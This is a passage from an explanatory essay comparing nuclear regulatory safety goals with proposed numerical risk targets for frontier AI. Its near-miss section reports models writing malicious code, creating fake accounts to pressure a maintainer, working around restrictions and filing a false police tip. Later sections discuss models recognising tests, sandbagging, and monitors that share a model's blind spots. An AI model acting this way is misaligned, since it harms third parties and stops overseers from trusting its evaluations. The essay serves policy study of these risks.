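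Owners will also need to know when they can modify such plants without NRC approval. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC judges changes by their effect on CDF and LERF, metrics that may not exist for these designs. In June 2026 the NRC issued a separate guide, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, for plants licensed with the NEI method. For Part 53 plants, the proposed rule would have used a 25 percent change in safety margin as a threshold for requiring approval. The NRC dropped the fixed figure after Duffey warned that it could discourage owners from building in large margins.

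Another rule may help with the shortage of data. In October, acting under Executive Order 14300, the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, reports that applicants can also rely on analyses and test data. Demonstrations can show how fuel and cooling systems behave, but they provide little evidence about rare accidents. Ten reactors running for three years without a serious accident would rule out only accident frequencies above about one per 10 reactor-years.

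For the smallest reactors, the NRC may move further from numerical risk estimates. In April it proposed Part 57, a licensing rule for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks. The NRC says the rule uses simplified safety requirements and is intended for rapid, high-volume deployment. If companies build hundreds of identical reactors, a small error in the estimated risk of one could matter much more across the fleet.

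## Nuclear safety goals as a model for AI risk targets

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that helps a biologist design a drug might also help someone design a weapon, and some researchers worry that future models could escape human control. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to mitigate risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). This is only part of a safety goal, because it defines how severe the harm must be but not how unlikely developers must make it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rates it would accept from high-risk AI.

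Several researchers want to fill this gap with ideas from nuclear regulation, but they disagree about which ideas to borrow. It is also doubtful whether anyone could check that a model met a numerical target.

### Who wants to borrow what

AI companies decide when a model needs stronger safeguards mainly by testing what it can do. For example, a company might restrict a model that gives novices real help in making a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a trigger a capability threshold and contrasts it with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm.

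"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a capability could lead to harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. The paper's precedent is the practice of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which uses its safety goals to help decide what safety measures to require. Most other industries compare the risk of each activity directly with a limit.

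Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they consider estimates of AI risk very unreliable, and warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. They therefore want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, proposes that AI regulation adopt nuclear power's division of responsibility. It contrasts nuclear power, where governments define acceptable risk and operators have to prove that they meet it, with AI, where companies define acceptable risk and governments can investigate only if the companies let them. The study overstates the contrast by claiming that the NRC requires operators to keep core damage below 10⁻⁴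 per reactor-year and large releases below 10⁻⁶, since neither figure is a legal limit. Still, the NRC wrote its own goals and can shut a plant down.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, outline a fuller system in which developers would estimate the risk, independent experts would audit the estimate, and a regulator would compare it with a limit before allowing deployment. The researchers, most of them at the research group SaferAI, also want to copy the way nuclear regulators combine PRA with fixed tests that a plant must pass. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. Nuclear regulators have not achieved this, so European ones demand only "practical" elimination.

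Some proposals from 2026 do not need accident frequencies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, proposes defence in depth without a numerical goal. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he wants the industry to copy the layers of safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power, and Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

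According to the columnist Koch, the computer scientist Stuart Russell would require developers to show that the risk of losing control of a model is below a defined numerical threshold. Russell compares the one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown that society accepts with the risk of human extinction from AI, which some chief executives put closer to one in 10. His nuclear figure is too strict, since regulators commonly accept a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ and reserve 10⁻⁶ for large releases. The executives' figure is probably not yearly. Neither correction narrows the gap between the two risks much, because extinction is far worse than a meltdown.

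*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the public should choose the numerical limits on AI risk, and that AI companies have taken over that decision. It cites Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who proposed limits on reactor risk, for the view that in a democracy an expert's role ends with measuring the risk. It also describes the older safety thresholds as products of broad democratic deliberation. The NRC did hold workshops and publish drafts for comment, but five appointed commissioners chose the 0.1 percent figure by judgment. The nuclear precedent therefore supports having a public body choose the number more clearly than it supports involving the public in the choice.

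### A measurable failure short of disaster

Core damage is a useful measure for most of today's reactors because it is a physical event that normally comes before serious harm to the public. Analysts can estimate how often it will happen without predicting deaths.

AI has no agreed equivalent to a core melt. A dangerous capability is more like the radioactive material in the core, because it is a source of danger that may never cause harm. Touzet and colleagues similarly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself.

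Companies also set their thresholds differently. When Anterola and colleagues compared company policies on cyberattacks in July 2026, OpenAI's "High" threshold depended on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depended on how much extra harm the model could cause, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

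Many AI developers judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use inconsistent baselines. If every company measures its new model against its competitors' latest ones, each release may seem to add little while the total risk keeps rising. The nuclear health objectives avoid this because they compare a plant with the ordinary risks of accidents and cancer, which do not increase when another utility builds a reactor.

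A closer equivalent to core damage might be a model getting around a restriction and acting on an outside system without permission. People can observe and count such events, and most would do little harm. But a regulator would also need to know how often they lead to disaster. Nuclear analysts estimate the corresponding figure, the chance of a large release after core damage, by studying how containments fail.

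### Designs that change within months

A reactor stays largely the same for decades, so a PRA finished this year will mostly describe next year's plant too. AI developers often replace their leading models within months. They can also connect an existing model to new tools, which may let it do things that earlier tests did not cover. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, instead of the model alone.

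Software has a large advantage over reactors because it is much easier to test many times. By the 3/N rule from the first section, three million tasks without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks. A developer can reach that number by running many copies of a model at once, whereas no reactor fleet could accumulate three million reactor-years. However, the result applies only to the version tested and to tasks like those in the test, and a catastrophe may depend on a request or a combination of tools that nobody tried.

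### No failure rates for components

Nuclear analysts can draw on failure records for pumps, valves and generators, but an AI model has no comparable parts that engineers can test separately. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers "grow" a model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, rather than assembling it from designed components.

To estimate AI risk, analysts use expert judgment. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The answers can go into an event tree, but there are few real attacks to check them against. Early reactor analysts had the same problem, and their estimates differed enormously.

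Shared causes of failure may be a greater problem in AI than in reactors. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks, and a second model monitoring it misses 1 in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the same model and misses half the attempts because it has the same blind spots, one gets through once in 2,000 tasks, or 50 times as often. Unless developers could show that Robinson's layers fail for different reasons, the layers would add much less protection than the same number of independent ones.

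### Operating experience and near misses

The nuclear industry's thousands of reactor-years are too few to confirm a frequency of 10⁻⁶, but enough to cast doubt on a claim that the historical average was 10⁻⁵. The NRC's precursor programme adds evidence from near misses.

AI has no unit of exposure comparable to the reactor-year. A model-year would count the same for a model used by a few hundred researchers as for one used by hundreds of millions of people. Counting tasks would be fairer for everyday errors, but tasks can last seconds or days and can give the AI very different powers.

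Near misses are starting to appear in public reports. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In the same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described other cases, in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

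These reports describe what went wrong, but not how close the events came to serious harm. An analyst following the NRC's precursor method would take the malicious code as given and estimate the chance that the maintainer would accept it, that users would install it, and that nobody would notice in time. Without agreed figures for these steps, nobody can add up such incidents across companies as the NRC does across plants.

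The record is probably also incomplete. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and according to *Fortune* it took two months for anyone to detect and report it. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, but this rule can miss harmless incidents that would serve as warnings. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* describes "a string of near misses" with no system to prevent the next one.

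### From a capability to an amount of harm

Physics limits what can happen in a reactor. Models of severe accidents were still uncertain in 1986, but researchers could use experiments to find and correct the models' errors.

For AI misuse, the corresponding model has to predict what criminals will do. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for each type of attack:

Expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

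The harm due to AI is the total harm with the model minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Suppose that without the model, criminals make 100,000 attempts a year on small companies, 1 in 100 succeeds, and each success costs $200,000. The yearly harm is $200 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 120,000 and the success rate to 1.5 in 100, the harm rises to $360 million, of which AI accounts for $160 million. If the true success rate with the model is 3 in 100, AI accounts for $520 million, more than three times as much.

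The formula also reflects who can use the model. If restricting it to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a quarter, the $160 million becomes $40 million. A model that anyone can download may do more harm than one offered through a company's servers, because users can remove its safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues chose their own values for the number of attempts, the success rates and the effect of restricting access, and present them as illustrations. Even their estimate of the total damage from cybercrime without AI, which they take from other research, ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Their evidence on capability comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and success there does not show how often real attacks succeed. They found too little evidence to propose any limit for biological weapons.

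Developers can avoid these estimates by arguing that a model is no worse than existing ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on writing structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, warns that this weakens the argument's logic. Such comparisons show that a model adds little risk, but not that the existing risk is acceptable.

### Access for regulators and auditors

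The NRC has inspectors at every American plant and can order changes or withhold a licence. Even with this access, regulators can still miss a problem, as they did with the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Government testers of AI have much less power, since their access depends on the developers' consent, as Behrens and Özcan point out. They also describe an outside group that did not have enough time to finish its tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The British institute's test in July went deeper, since it ran the model with its protections against cyber misuse switched off, but that test did not give the institute the right to demand another.

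The United States moved toward outside audits in September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. In a strongly critical opinion piece, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) reports that the companies promised independent external audits, internal controls and board-level supervision, but objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own policy, but not whether the risk is acceptable, because nobody has set a numerical limit.

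*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further and proposes stationing independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. They could watch decisions while a company is still training a model. They would still lack some information because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, the companies know their models but governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

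### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

The 1986 policy left out sabotage because the NRC had no basis for measuring its risk, and the agency regulates plant security through separate rules. An AI risk target that left out deliberate attacks would lose much of its purpose. Terrorists and criminals choose their methods after seeing the defences, so last year's failure rate may not apply after they adapt. For misuse, the NRC's security rules may therefore be a better precedent than its safety goals.

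An AI model can also distort safety measurements by behaving differently when it recognises a test, which it may do from the wording of a task or from its artificial surroundings. A diesel generator, by contrast, starts no more reliably during an inspection than at other times. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test. The lower attack rate could mean that the models are safer or that they behave better when they recognise a test, and more tests of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

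Touzet and colleagues warn that risk estimates could become less useful if models routinely "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability. They also explain why a fixed list of design-basis accidents would not work for AI. General-purpose models can behave in too many ways to list, they can find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. Jackson and colleagues conclude that PRA needs significant adaptation, because it assumes that analysts can broadly identify in advance the ways a system can fail. That assumption was already too optimistic at Fukushima Daiichi, where the published risk figures left out tsunamis.

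### Applying the 0.1 percent rule to everyone

Under the 0.1 percent rule of 1986, the average person living within a mile of a plant may face an added risk of prompt death of 5 in 10 million a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI threshold may have to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models globally. With 8 billion people as neighbours, the same individual risk gives:

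5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,000,000,000 = 4,000 expected deaths a year

If 1,000 people live within a mile of a nuclear plant, the objective allows one expected death among them every 2,000 years. The AI target allows the same risk to each person but 4,000 expected deaths a year, eight million times as many. If the limit applied to each model separately, as the nuclear one applies to each plant, 20 models could together cause 80,000 expected deaths a year.

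Very different patterns of harm would meet the target equally well. The last column below counts N deaths in one accident as N^1.2, a weighting the NRC's advisory committee proposed in 1980.

| Pattern of harm | Expected deaths per year | Weighted deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 separate accidents a year, each killing one person | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| One catastrophe every 1,000 years, killing 4 million | 4,000 | 84,000 |
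| A 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone | 4,000 | 380,000 |

Courts and insurers could deal with many of the separate accidents, and developers could learn from them, but nobody could learn from the last case. Under the committee's exponent, the last case counts as 96 times worse than the first. Many people would still consider that factor far too low because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

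A separate limit on large accidents would help, but the existing ones are too lenient for extinction risks. Britain's target for accidents that kill 100 or more people has an upper value of 10⁻⁵ a year and a lower value of 10⁻⁷. A 1 in 2 million yearly chance of extinction falls between them, so a British inspector could tolerate it if the owner had done everything reasonably practicable. Russell suggests a threshold of one in 100 million for extinction. If that is a yearly figure, it is 50 times stricter than the last row of the table.

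A regulator could instead copy limits for large accidents from other industries, but these vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. Russell, as quoted by NDTV, wants governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

The AI target would be hard to check even for ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so 4,000 more would not show up in the statistics. Investigators would have to decide case by case whether a person would have died without the model. The nuclear objectives count only harm, but investigators would also have to decide whether to subtract the lives that AI saves, for example through better medicines.

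### Setting a target before anyone can measure it

Supporters of AI targets can reply that nuclear regulators also set goals before they had good measurements. In 1986 PRA was only 11 years old, the Lewis panel had criticised its absolute figures, and the Commission admitted that its estimates were very uncertain. Waiting also risks delaying regulation until after a disaster. The NRC adopted its goals only after the accident at Three Mile Island, and Russell told NDTV that one AI chief executive considers a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

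The comparison is partly fair. The Commission's estimates were poor, but it knew what it was estimating and already had records of reactor and equipment failures. AI regulators would have to choose a number while researchers still disagree about what counts as a failure. A provisional number, like Japan's caesium goal, could still be useful now if the regulator stated that it was provisional and set a date for reviewing it.

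A more persuasive reply is that the nuclear goals never depended on proving that each plant met them. They worked mainly through other rules, such as the chart that NRC staff use to screen backfits and the limits on how much risk a plant owner may add. Koessler and colleagues recommend this use. An AI regulator could use a target to decide which capabilities call for stronger security or slower release, without requiring anyone to certify that a model's risk was below 5 in 10 million.

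Indirect use still requires a link between the target and something measurable. The NRC could work back from deaths to releases because it had calculated how likely a severe release at the Surry plant was to kill a nearby resident. Anterola and colleagues could make the equivalent link for AI only by assuming values for cyberattacks. Indirect use can also weaken safety. When NRC staff considered filtered vents, the low calculated cancer risk became an argument against requiring them. An AI company could likewise cite a low risk estimate to resist a safeguard whose main purpose is to protect against errors in that estimate.

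A target can also lead people to measure risk. Once Finland set frequency limits, owners had to calculate their plants' risk and the regulator had to learn to review the calculations. The failed attempt to set a biological limit for AI also helped, by revealing what evidence is missing. But the estimates people produce can be unrealistic, as TEPCO's were for Fukushima Daiichi.

Regulators could reduce this danger by starting with requirements that an inspector can verify. Touzet and colleagues describe the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which certifies a boat only on evidence that someone can confirm by observation, measurement or test. It does not accept PRA results because nobody can verify them. An AI regulator could require a developer to show that a model cannot reach the open internet during dangerous tests, or that its monitors do not share the model's blind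 spots. It could also limit how many times per million tasks a model acts outside its permissions, and have outside auditors count the violations. That limit would not measure the probability of a catastrophe, but companies could report their performance against it now, and the counts would supply some of the failure data that a risk target needs.
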